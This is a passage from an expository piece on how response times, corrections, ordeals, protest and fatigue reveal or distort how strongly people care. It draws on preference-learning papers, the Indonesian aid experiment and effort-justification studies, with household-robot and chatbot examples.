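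Psychologists describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a person as gathering evidence over time. The total evidence starts at zero and moves toward option A or option B, partly at random. Its average movement per unit of time, m, is called the drift and represents the strength of the preference. The person chooses A when the total reaches a boundary at a, or B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher boundary and so needs more evidence before choosing.

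*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the two formulas that connect this process to what an observer sees:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2am))

average time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a scale of 2a. In the second, tanh(am) rises from 0 towards 1 as am increases. When m is zero, the average time is a². The average leaves out the time spent reading the options.

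| Strength (m) | Hasty person (a = 1) chooses A | Average time | Cautious person (a = 2) chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | Almost always | 0.50 |

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. A hasty person with a preference strength of 2 has a 70 percent chance of choosing A in all 20 comparisons, and one with a strength of 4 nearly always will. Their choices often look identical, but the second person takes about half as long. When preferences are weak, the choices vary enough to be informative, and the times hardly differ.

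Response time alone is ambiguous. An average of 1.00 could come from a hasty person with no preference or from a cautious one with a preference of strength 2. Combining times with choices separates the two cases. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, a person's average choice is tanh(am), and dividing it by their average time gives m/a, the strength of the preference divided by the person's caution. The hasty person gets 0 and the cautious one gets 1. Because the ratio still depends on caution, it can be used to rank one person's preferences but not to tell which of two people cares more.

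The 2024 paper uses this ratio to find a person's favourite option within a limited time. It tests the method on simulated people, whose strengths and boundaries were estimated from three published datasets of real choices and response times. For all three datasets, using response times and choices together led to fewer mistakes than using choices alone, even when the method wasn't given the time people took to read the options.

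A labeler may also choose quickly because the difference between two answers is easy to spot, even if it matters little. In Whitfill and Slocum's two pairs of answers, a labeler might notice the spelling mistake at once but need a minute to recognise the dangerous health advice. The drift-diffusion model would then estimate a stronger preference for the pair with the spelling mistake.

### When estimated times are wrong

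When a dataset contains each comparison only once, a developer has to estimate the average response time for a pair from similar pairs. The developer divides by this time to estimate the strength of a preference, so an error in the time causes an error in the strength. If the true strength is 2 and the estimated time is 10 percent too long, the estimated strength is 1.82.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training objective that largely removes this error. It starts with a rough estimate of strength, r₀, which can come from choices alone, and a rough estimate of the average time, t. With a set to 1, it then looks for the strength r that minimises the average of

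(choice − (time − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

With enough data on one pair, the solution is

r = r₀ + (true strength − r₀) × (true average time / t)

The solution equals the true strength if either t or r₀ is right, even if the other is wrong. If the true strength is 2 and both t and r₀ are 10 percent too high, r₀ is 2.2 and the solution is 2.2 − 0.2/1.1, or about 2.02, which is about 1 percent too high.

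Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. In their experiments, the method beat both learning from choices alone and dividing by the estimated time. One experiment used a large collection of real prompts and AI-generated images, but a program generated the choices and response times. The results are therefore good evidence that the mathematics works if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but they don't show whether people follow it.

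### Comparing people only with themselves

Kaufmann and colleagues rely less on the drift-diffusion model. Their method, ResponseRank, compares response times only within groups of similar choices, usually those of a single annotator, where the link between speed and strength of preference is most reliable.

Suppose Ada takes 2, 4 and 9 seconds over three comparisons, and Ben, who reads more slowly, takes 6, 12 and 27 seconds over the same three. If faster responses are taken to mean stronger preferences, ranking all six times together would put Ben's second-strongest preference below Ada's weakest. ResponseRank ranks each person's times separately, which puts the three comparisons in the same order for both.

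It then trains a reward model to reproduce the order of each list. Take a list of two choices, and let s₁ be the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer for the faster choice, and s₂ the same difference for the slower one. The model gives this order a probability of

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, which comes last in every list. Including this comparison pushes the other differences above zero, so the model also learns which answer the person chose. The probability is 0.49 with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, and 0.22 with the values swapped. Training therefore favours the larger difference for the faster choice. For a list with one choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

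ResponseRank uses only the order of the response times, so if a labeler answers the door in the middle of a comparison, the only effect is to move that comparison to the bottom of one list. But the order doesn't show how much stronger one preference is than the next, and the method never compares the strength of one labeler's preferences with another's.

On synthetic data in which simulated annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model to predict choices equally well. It also recovered relative preference strengths more accurately. A method that converted response times directly into strengths, without accounting for the differences in speed, did worse than using no response times.

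Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, and found that the times were not a useful guide to preference strength. They suspect this was because the recorded times also covered other work, such as rating the strength of the preference and explaining the choice.

ResponseRank did improve when it used agreement between annotators instead of response time. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference "clear" or "slight" raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement is easy to collect, but it can be high even on things people care little about, such as an obvious spelling mistake.

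### Averaging over strangers

ResponseRank needs data showing which choices came from the same person, but many datasets are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate a group's average preference even if each person makes only one choice.

Suppose three people slightly prefer answer A, with a strength of 0.5 each, and a fourth strongly prefers B, with a strength of 4. All have a boundary of 1. On average, the group prefers B by 0.625. But the first three each choose A 73 percent of the time and the fourth almost never does, so the group chooses A about 55 percent of the time. A model trained only on choices would rank A above B no matter how much data it had.

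The fourth person also decides almost four times as fast as the others. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that quick choices count for more. They prove that the weighted average equals the group's true average preference if the boundary is known, and they show how to estimate the boundary from the response times.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If caution varies, hasty people will appear to care more than they do, and the method will give their choices too much weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may differ between annotators and over time.

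They tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They scored each method by how closely its estimate pointed in the same direction as the average of separate estimates for each person, with 1 as a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method that used response times scored about 0.998, while the one that used only choices levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement is consistent with the theory but small, because choices alone already gave a close match.

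### Which results use real response times

| Work | Where the times came from | Result of using them |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulated, from models fitted to real people | Fewer mistakes in finding a favourite |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Smaller errors in estimated rewards |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, synthetic data | Simulated | Same accuracy with 61–83% of the data |
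| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Real, from comparing chatbot answers | No useful improvement |
| Echenique and colleagues | Real, from choices about money | A slightly closer estimate of the average |

Only one of these tests used real response times from people judging language models, and it found no benefit. People can choose between two sums of money in seconds, with little reading, but two long answers can take minutes to read, so the response time depends mostly on their length. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so there have been few opportunities to repeat the test with a simpler task.

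A writing assistant that logged time would have to separate the time a user spends deciding from the effort they put into the correction. It might count the pause before the first keystroke as deciding and everything after that as effort. This would work when Ben spots a clumsy sentence at once and then spends a minute rewriting it. But he does all his checking of the sales figure before he types anything, so the log would show an hour's pause followed by one second of typing, and the assistant's estimate of how much he cared which figure was right would be far too low.

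## Why the same cost means different things for different people

A log that recorded all of Ben's hour with the accounts still wouldn't show how much that hour mattered to him. An hour is a bigger sacrifice for someone with two jobs than for someone with a free afternoon, and pushing hard is more taxing for someone with a bad shoulder. So two people who make the same effort may care by very different amounts.

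Suppose Ada has a well-paid job, little free time and arthritis, while Ben is fit and lives on a small pension. The robot is heading for the carpet, and either of them would have to cross the room to stop it.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a dry carpet | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Time it takes to correct the robot | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Value of a minute | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Pain of pushing the arm | $1.50 | None |
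| Total cost of a correction | $3.00 | $0.20 |

Ben corrects the robot every time and Ada never does, so a robot that counted corrections would infer that only Ben minds a wet carpet, even though Ada minds twice as much in dollars. If Ada did get up to correct the robot one day, that correction would imply that avoiding a wet carpet is worth more than $3 to her, 15 times the lower bound implied by one of Ben's corrections.

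### An ordeal in 400 villages

Economists call a burden an ordeal when it sorts people by how much they want or need something. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that ordeals could direct aid to the poor. If people have to stand in line for free food, the rich tend to stay away because they lose more income for every hour they wait. The argument depends on the wait being a smaller burden for the people the food is meant to help.

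*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested an ordeal in an Indonesian government programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for up to six years. Officials can't observe how much a family consumes, so they estimate it from about 30 questions on things like the family's roof and whether they own a motorbike. This asset test produces many errors.

The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one, officials followed their usual procedure. They drew up a list of possible recipients with village leaders, tested them at home and enrolled those who passed. In the other, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test. Applying cost a family about $1.70 in time and travel on average. The researchers had already surveyed about 4,000 households, so they could compare applicants with everyone else.

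Poorer families were much more likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of consumption, 61 percent applied, compared with 39 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the 95th percentile. Among families with similar asset scores, those who consumed less were also more likely to apply, so the applications contained information that the test did not capture.

| Share of households that received aid | Application required | Automatic screening |
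|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5 percent | 16% | 7% |
| Richer half | 1% | 2.5% |

Recipients consumed 21 percent less per person where families had to apply. Adjusting for location reduced the difference to 11 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. In a larger sample of recipients, the difference was 18 to 19 percent with or without the adjustment.

Within the villages that required applications, the researchers also varied the distance to the registration site, which averaged 0.27 kilometres in some villages and 1.83 in others. The nearer site raised the share of families who applied by 5.8 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on the mix of rich and poor applicants, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Requiring people to apply had improved the selection of recipients, but making them travel farther mostly reduced the number of applicants.

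### Why a harder ordeal didn't help

One possible reason is that an hour in line costs the rich more money but may reduce the welfare of the poor more. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* (2013), an earlier version of the study, makes this point. If a rich person earns four times as much per hour as a poor person, an hour's wait costs the rich person four times as many dollars. If each dollar matters four times as much to the poor person, the wait is equally bad for both. If it matters more than that, the wait is worse for the poor person.

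The rich may also travel differently. An extra kilometre to the site takes little time by bus but much more on foot. Chance events, such as a sick child or a bad mood, can also keep anyone at home. Alatas and colleagues built a model of the decision to apply and used it to test several explanations. Giving everyone in the model the same travel costs made little difference to how well the more distant site selected the poor, but removing the random personal reasons made that site better at selecting them.

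Richer families applied less often mainly because they expected to fail the test. When the researchers changed their model so that every family expected the same chance of success, rich and poor applied at nearly the same rate. In the threshold model, a family applies if p × D > c, and the families differed mainly in p, their expected chance of success. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6 percent chance of receiving aid if it applied, so even a short trip could deter it. The 2013 version estimated that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to have a detectable further effect on who applied.

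This explanation comes from the model, because the experiment didn't vary what families expected. If the explanation is right, an application was mainly evidence that a family thought it would qualify, and only weak evidence of how badly it needed the money. A company that receives many frivolous complaints might likewise do better to use a short form and check each complaint carefully than to use a long form, which would also deter people with serious complaints.

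### When one ordeal is better than another

Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024), in *Comparison of Screening Devices*, explain how much an observer can learn from the effort people make. If a benefit is worth v dollars to someone and each unit of effort costs them c dollars, they will accept up to v/c units of effort to get it. Yang and colleagues call this ratio r. The same ratio of gain to difficulty determined who held down the robot's button.

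One person might value a dry carpet at $6 and lose $3 with each correction, while another values it at 40 cents and loses 20 cents. Both value a dry carpet at twice what a correction costs them, so their effort can't show that the first person values it 15 times as much as the second.

An ordeal can still be useful if people with high ratios tend to be the ones the designer most wants to help. Let λ be the importance the designer gives to an extra dollar for a particular person, and let r* be the ratio of someone who finds the ordeal only just not worth completing. Each person who completes it then adds

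λv × (1 − r*/r)

to total welfare. The first part, λv, is how much the designer values giving that person the benefit. The second is the share of the benefit that the person has left after paying the cost. One ordeal is at least as good as another if the total over all recipients is at least as large however many benefits there are to give out.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the second part matters more than the first. A designer has enough $1 grants for two of three equally large groups, and weights a dollar at 3 for the poor, 1 for the middle class and 0 for the rich. The table adds specific costs to their example.

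| Group | Weight | Cost of ordeal A | Left after A | Cost of ordeal B | Left after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 | $0.98 | $0.02 | $0.005 | $0.995 |
| Middle class | 1 | $0.99 | $0.01 | $1.00 | Doesn't apply |
| Rich | 0 | $1.00 | Doesn't apply | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Ordeal A selects exactly the groups the designer wants, but going through it uses up nearly the whole value of the grant for them. The weighted gain is only 0.07 for every three people, one from each group. Under ordeal B, the rich get money instead of the middle class, but the weighted gain is still 2.985 because the poor find the ordeal so easy. A lottery with no ordeal would produce a gain of 2.67, far more than ordeal A.

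Large differences in cost therefore help when the people the designer wants to reach have the lowest costs. But when the benefit is money, Yang and colleagues prove that an ordeal works less well if costs also vary for reasons unrelated to need, or if people can pay someone a fixed price to do it for them. Dworczak's *Equity-efficiency trade-off in quasi-linear environments* shows that an ordeal can be a better way to hand out a fixed sum of money than equal payments to everyone if the people with the lowest costs value a dollar more than twice as much as the average person does.

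Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study random differences in cost among job applicants. AI tools make it easy for some applicants to produce an impressive cover letter, whether or not they would be good at the job. As these differences grow, the best policy for an employer who also counts the cost to applicants approaches ignoring the letters and choosing by work history and qualifications. When the differences are smaller, the employer can hire people with strong records directly and let some of the others qualify through a demanding written application. The result assumes that, among applicants with the same record, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job. Long complaints may likewise become weaker evidence of how much users care if some users write them with software and others don't.

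The problem is worse for a designer who has no information about how cost and willingness to wait are related. In a model by Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a person's payoff is

w × (θq − t)

Here w is how much a minute matters to the person, θ is how many minutes the good is worth to them, q is their chance of getting it and t is how long they wait. Because w multiplies everything else, it never affects which option they choose, so no rules would let a designer infer it from their choices. In the worst case, the people to whom a minute matters most are those willing to wait the least. Kang proves that a lottery with no waiting gives the best guarantee against this. But planning for the worst case is very cautious, and a designer with some evidence about people's costs may do better with an ordeal such as waiting.

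The kind of waiting also matters. Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, distinguishes standing in a queue from receiving something late. An hour in a queue is about equally unpleasant for a patient with a minor complaint and one with a serious injury, but a month's delay in treatment is much worse for the injured patient. When there is only one kind of good to allocate, Tokarski proves that replacing late delivery with queues or fees can make some people better off and nobody worse off. A company that fixes every reported fault a month late is therefore imposing a particularly bad ordeal, since the delay hurts the users who care most.

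### When protest is harder for the poor

In the classic argument for ordeals, the burden is easier for the poor than for the rich. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause, 2020) considers the opposite case. Protesting takes time, money and organisation, so it is harder for groups with little of them. A legislator who sees such a group protest can infer that the group cares a great deal.

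Suppose a well-funded group and a poor group are each equally likely to care about an issue a little (a strength of 4) or a lot (a strength of 12). In the same units, protesting costs the well-funded group 2 and the poor group 10. The well-funded group will protest either way, so its protest leaves the chance that it cares a lot at 50 percent. The poor group will protest only if it cares a lot, so its protest raises that chance to 100 percent. A legislator who ignored the difference in cost would treat the two protests as equally strong evidence.

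Gause compared votes in the US Congress from the early and mid-1990s with protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties that the *New York Times* reported. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of people who didn't protest. They were also more likely to support protesters from racial and ethnic minorities, low-income groups and grassroots groups than protesters with more resources. Gause's later book, *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), reports that a legislator's party, race and risk of losing the next election affect how strong this pattern is but rarely reverse it.

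The votes are evidence of how legislators responded, but they don't measure how strongly anyone felt. Legislators may have responded to publicity or feared disruption. A national newspaper may also report a poor group's protest only when it is unusually large, which would make the poor groups in the data look more committed than poor protesters in general. To infer how much protesters care, a legislator also has to know what the protest cost them. If a wealthy donor pays for the buses and placards, a group in which few members care much can look like one that made a large sacrifice.

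A supportive vote may also fall short of what protesters need. According to UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, legislators often want to deal with an issue, but no real improvement follows. In *The Democratic Value of Costly Protest*, the book's closing chapter, Gause asks whether a democracy can keep requiring such demanding and unequal participation.

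### Adjusting for unequal costs

The safest adjustment is to compare each person only with themselves, as ResponseRank does with response times. If Ada once got up to save the carpet but has never got up to straighten a cushion, the carpet probably matters more to her, however much her arthritis hurts. This works as long as getting up is about equally hard for her each time. But it can't show who cares more when Ada wants the robot to go around the carpet and Ben wants it to take the short way across.

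Another approach is to give everyone an equal budget, such as the voting credits described earlier. Ben then can't outvote Ada just because he has more time or a stronger arm. But someone who cares ten times as much about every issue still gets no more influence than anyone else. Even with equal budgets, reading about each issue and using the voting screen are harder for some people than for others.

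A robot could instead estimate each person's costs and correct for them. It might offer Ada and Ben money to make corrections that neither of them cares about. If Ada accepts no less than $3 and Ben no less than 20 cents, those amounts are what a correction costs each of them in dollars. But once they realise that a higher cost gives their corrections more weight, both have a reason to demand more. The robot could check their demands against medical records or wages, but many people would object.

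Estimates of cost based on wages also miss a lot. Alatas and colleagues calculated the cost of a family's time from its spending and the hours it worked, which doesn't account for difficulties such as a bad knee. Using a model, they estimated that applying had an average unmeasured cost of about $8, perhaps for psychological reasons, on top of the $1.70 they had measured.

It may be easier to let people choose between paying a fee and going through an ordeal, such as waiting. In Australia, for example, patients with less serious emergencies can wait at a free hospital department or pay a clinic to see them quickly. In *Equitable screening*, Tokarski (2025) proves that a designer who wants equally deserving people to receive the same amount can't do this by charging money alone, unless everyone gets the same amount. Ordeals alone work only in special cases. Offering both gives the designer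 much more freedom, provided that the rich find the fees easier and the poor find the ordeals easier. Tokarski notes that complicated forms often fail this condition because they put off people with low incomes most.

A household robot could similarly accept either a push or a spoken instruction repeated several times, so that Ada could correct it without hurting her hands. But the robot would then have to decide how many repetitions equal one push. Yang and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions, a choice between ordeals makes selection worse, because everyone picks the one they find easier and their costs become more similar. This doesn't conflict with Tokarski's result, because Tokarski asks whether equally deserving people receive the same amount, while Yang and colleagues ask how to achieve the most welfare.

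### People who cannot pay the cost at all

None of these adjustments can reveal the preferences of someone who never gives feedback. If protesting cost the poor group 15 instead of 10, the group would stay home whether it cared a little or a lot, so a legislator would learn nothing from its silence.

Suppose a robot tidies the corridors of a care home with ten residents. Six can walk over and push its arm to correct it, and four use wheelchairs and can't reach the arm. The robot leaves chairs along the walls. The six walkers like somewhere to rest, so they correct the robot whenever it takes the chairs away. The other four can't get past the chairs. If the robot learned only from corrections, it would become more and more confident that the chairs belong there. It would be better to treat the four residents' preferences as unknown than to assume they are content. But filling the gap with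 the average view of the other six would repeat the mistake, because using a wheelchair is both why the four can't push the robot and why they need a clear corridor.

In the Indonesian villages that required applications, 39 percent of households at the 5th percentile didn't apply, and 84 percent of the poorest households received nothing. Automatic screening left out 93 percent of the poorest. Officials came to people's homes, but they gave the full test to only about a third of households, so they may never have met many of the poorest. When Alatas and colleagues simulated testing every household, fewer of the very poor were left out than when they had to apply, though the difference was only weakly significant. A care home that wants to know what all its residents prefer would have to ask every one of them, including those the staff rarely hear from.

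### Whether strength can be compared across people

Even with perfect estimates of Ada's and Ben's costs, a robot would still need a way to compare a minute or a dollar of hers with one of his. The table compares how much they care about the carpet in four ways. It uses the values from the start of this section and also assumes that a dollar matters three times as much to Ben, who has less money, and that the most valuable thing the robot does is worth $8 to Ada and $5 to Ben.

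| Measure | Ada | Ben | Who seems to care more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of their own time | 4 | 5 | Ben |
| Dollars | 2 | 1 | Ada |
| Dollars, adjusted for how much each one matters | 2 | 3 | Ben |
| Share of the most valuable thing the robot does | 25% | 20% | Ada |

Observing more of Ada's and Ben's choices wouldn't show which row is right, because doubling all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices. Choosing a row therefore requires a judgment about fairness, such as that everyone's time counts equally or that a dollar should count for more when it goes to someone poor. A robot that adds up minutes of effort counts everyone's time equally, which is a judgment about fairness even if its designer never thought about it.

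People make rough comparisons of this kind all the time, and they often agree. Few would doubt that the blocked corridor matters more to a resident in a wheelchair than a place to rest matters to one who can easily walk back to their room. People can judge this without seeing how hard either resident would push the robot, because they know that the first can't get to dinner and the second is tired.

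## Fatigue, lost hope and effort that creates attachment

Comparing Ada only with herself removes the differences between her costs and Ben's, but it assumes that her own costs stay the same. After a day of supervising the robot, she may be tired or may have stopped believing that it responds to her. Her corrections would then change even if she still wanted a dry carpet as much as she did in the morning.

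### A rising cost

Suppose each correction is worth 3 to Ada and is certain to work. The first costs her 1, and each one she makes adds 0.2 to the cost of the next. The tenth costs 2.8, so she makes it. The eleventh would cost 3, as much as it is worth, so she stops. The robot keeps wetting the carpet, but a program that treats silence as approval records the problem as solved.

An observer who knew how the effort of correcting rises as she tires could infer from ten corrections followed by silence that each one is worth between 2.8 and 3 to her. That is far more precise than the bound from a single correction. Her tiredness has the same effect as moving Ben's chair progressively farther from the carpet.

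In the noisy version of the threshold model, her corrections fade gradually. The last column of the table shows the strength an observer would infer from how often she acts if they assumed a correction still cost her 1.

| Corrections already made | Cost of the next one | Chance that she makes it | Strength inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 84% | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 50% | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 16% | 0 |

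Her preference seems to disappear, although its strength is 3 throughout.

Real fatigue also depends on rest. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) found two hidden states of fatigue that change on different timescales and make people less willing to work for a reward. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest*, the model that best predicted how tired people said they felt had one component that rest removes and another that it does not. Suppose a break removes three quarters of the cost that Ada's ten corrections have added. Her next correction then costs 1.5 instead of 3, and she makes eight more before she stops again.

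### How much people tire

Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, measured fatigue among about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, whose survey interviews lasted about two and a half hours. They randomized the order of three blocks of questions, which moved some questions by as much as half an hour. A household's possessions and diet do not depend on when in the interview they are asked about, so any differences in the answers that the researchers found must come from the survey.

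When people could list as many items as they liked, an extra hour of survey time cut the number they listed by 26 to 64 percent. When the interviewer went through a fixed list, the extra hour made people 10 to 19 percent more likely to report nothing for a given item. Reported food spending fell by 25 percent. Similar effects appeared in phone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes, among people who had answered the same questions several times before. But fatigue is not inevitable, since Jeong and colleagues also cite an experiment with Kenyan farmers that found no effect.

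A text box labelled "What was wrong with this answer?" resembles the open questions, and a checklist of common faults resembles the fixed lists. Fatigue may therefore affect responses to a checklist less, though Jeong and colleagues did not randomly assign question types.

Tired people also give lower ratings of importance. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, asked people to rate the tasks that make up a job, with blocks of tasks in random order. On average, people rated tasks lower when the tasks appeared later in the survey. The effect on importance ratings was stronger among people who quit before the end.

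The evidence from people who label data is harder to interpret. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral, over about ten weeks. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of them also produced longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they label without paying attention.

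However, the last batches ran into exam season, when the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Fatigue may explain part of the decline, but so may scheduling. (Students who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together.)

Speed would have been a poor warning sign. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. Anyone who took quick choices as a sign of strong preferences would have concluded that these students were growing more passionate, when they had probably just had more practice.

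A similar ambiguity arises when people correct robots. In *I3L* (2026), three people supervised a robot arm as it learned to hang up mugs, with 75 attempts each over three rounds. Their cumulative intervention share fell from 16.1 to 11.8 percent for one person, from 34.6 to 19.9 percent for another and from 16.4 to 14.7 percent for the third. The researchers take this as a sign that the robot improved, which is likely, because it was trained on the corrections. But the supervisors' fatigue could have produced a similar decline even if the robot had learned nothing.

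People who train learning programs also give less feedback over time. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), feedback increased early in training and then "decreased dramatically". *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same decline in earlier work, along with a fall in the share of feedback that was praise. One explanation is tiredness. Another, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), is that a sensible trainer praises an action less and less as the program masters it. A fall in praise can therefore come from either a tired trainer or a satisfied one.

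### When feedback seems to do nothing

In the threshold model, tiredness raises c, the effort of giving feedback, whereas lost hope lowers p, the chance that it works. If a correction is worth 3 to Ada and the effort of giving it counts for 1 against that, she stops once she thinks it has less than a one in three chance of working, even if she is no more tired than when she began.

Before their experiment with the redesigned chatbot, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what goes wrong with chatbots and what they do about it. Eleven used chatbots regularly for complex work such as coding or research. Ten of the 16 complained that chatbots lose track of the original goal. One participant stopped giving feedback if a chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it wasn't working.

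Several users accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. The chat log does not record that work, so a user who cared enough to fix the answer looks the same as one who was satisfied.

Another participant said that if a kind of task takes seven prompts to get right, "I probably won't even try anymore". This is reasonable if each prompt takes a minute and the result saves only five minutes. But someone who has stopped trying will not find out that a newer version needs only one prompt, so their silence about the current system may reflect their experience with an older one.

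The interviews show that some people stay silent because they have lost hope, but 16 people are too few to show how common this is. The later experiment gives some indication of what restores hope. Participants wrote an average of 585 characters per piece of feedback with the redesigned chatbot, compared with 242 with ordinary ChatGPT, and the share of feedback that said what to change rose from 66 to 91 percent, even though some participants found the redesigned chatbot more demanding. One said that marking the good passages made them confident that the model would leave those alone, which suggests that people accept more effort when they expect it to work. However, the redesign changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the feedback improved because participants had more hope or because they could point to faults more easily.

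### Annoyance left over from earlier errors

Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also vented. One would usually "yell at it three or four times" before starting a new chat, and four others described similar behaviour. The third outburst may reflect the two earlier errors more than the latest one.

Suppose the force of Ben's push is twice the importance of the error, plus 1 for every error the robot has already made that day. The robot's first error is to wet the carpet, which has an importance of 5, so Ben pushes with a force of 10. Its tenth error is to knock a cushion crooked, which has an importance of only 1, but Ben pushes with a force of 11. An observer who compared the two pushes would conclude that Ben minds a crooked cushion more than a wet carpet.

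The extra force may still show how much Ben minds owning a robot that makes ten mistakes a day, which its manufacturer would want to know. But it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the cushion.

Habit can also make effort a poor guide to importance. Someone whose old robot ignored light touches may keep shoving the new one. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study attributed most repeated prompts to "sheer laziness", and a person with this habit will repeat a request whether the fault is trivial or serious.

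### Paying first and caring afterwards

In all these cases the preference stays the same while the behaviour changes, but effort can also change the preference. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) distinguish effort discounting, in which people value a thing less because it takes work to get, from effort justification, in which they like it more because they have already done the work.

If members of a club with a harsh initiation are unusually devoted to it, this may be because only keen people put up with the initiation, or because the initiation made them keen. In the classic experiment on effort justification, Aronson and Mills (1959, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*) separated these explanations by assigning initiations at random.

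Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. A third had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to test whether they were too embarrassed to take part. Another third read milder words, and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was the group talking, but was actually a recording the researchers had made as dull as possible.

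The women rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average total was 195.3 after the severe initiation, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 after none. The gap between severe and mild is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but its true size is uncertain because each group had 21 women. Only one woman refused the test, so the initiation filtered out hardly any of the less interested women.

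Aronson and Mills explained the result with cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A woman who had humiliated herself to join a boring group could feel better by deciding the group was interesting.

Later evidence is mixed. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity depended on whether they also received a reward. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, studied two real Dutch student organisations. One made its newcomers dig ditches, go short of food and sleep, and stand through roll calls of up to four hours, while the other's initiation was much gentler. The harsher initiation did not make newcomers like their group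 more, and in both organisations, newcomers in a worse mood tended to like their group less. But one organisation was all women and the other mixed, and they also differed in size and politics, so this is weaker evidence about cause than a randomised experiment would give.

Researchers also disagree about dissonance theory itself. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a failed attempt by many laboratories to repeat a 1983 experiment on the theory. In *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude* (2024), the replicators agree that this failure does not disprove the theory. Their experiment also studied compliance with a request rather than working to obtain something.

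Effort might raise value without any self-justification. *Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons* describes similar effects in pigeons and proposes that a reward seems better by contrast with the effort before it. If so, animals that push heavy doors or press switches in demand experiments may come to value the reward partly because of the effort.

### The IKEA effect

A correction often leaves the person with something they helped to make, such as a paragraph they rewrote. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, had 52 students either assemble a plain storage box or inspect an assembled one. The students then bid for the box under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rules, which gave them a reason to bid honestly. Builders bid an average of 78 cents and the others 48 cents. In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for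 it, while other people would pay 5 cents for the same object.

Effort created attachment only when the work succeeded. People who built a small Lego model bid twice as much for it as for their partner's, but the difference was no longer significant if they had to take theirs apart again. The effect also disappeared when people did not finish building a box. By analogy, a user who has fixed a paragraph may defend it more strongly than they wanted the change in the first place, while five failed attempts to get a chatbot to fix it may create no attachment.

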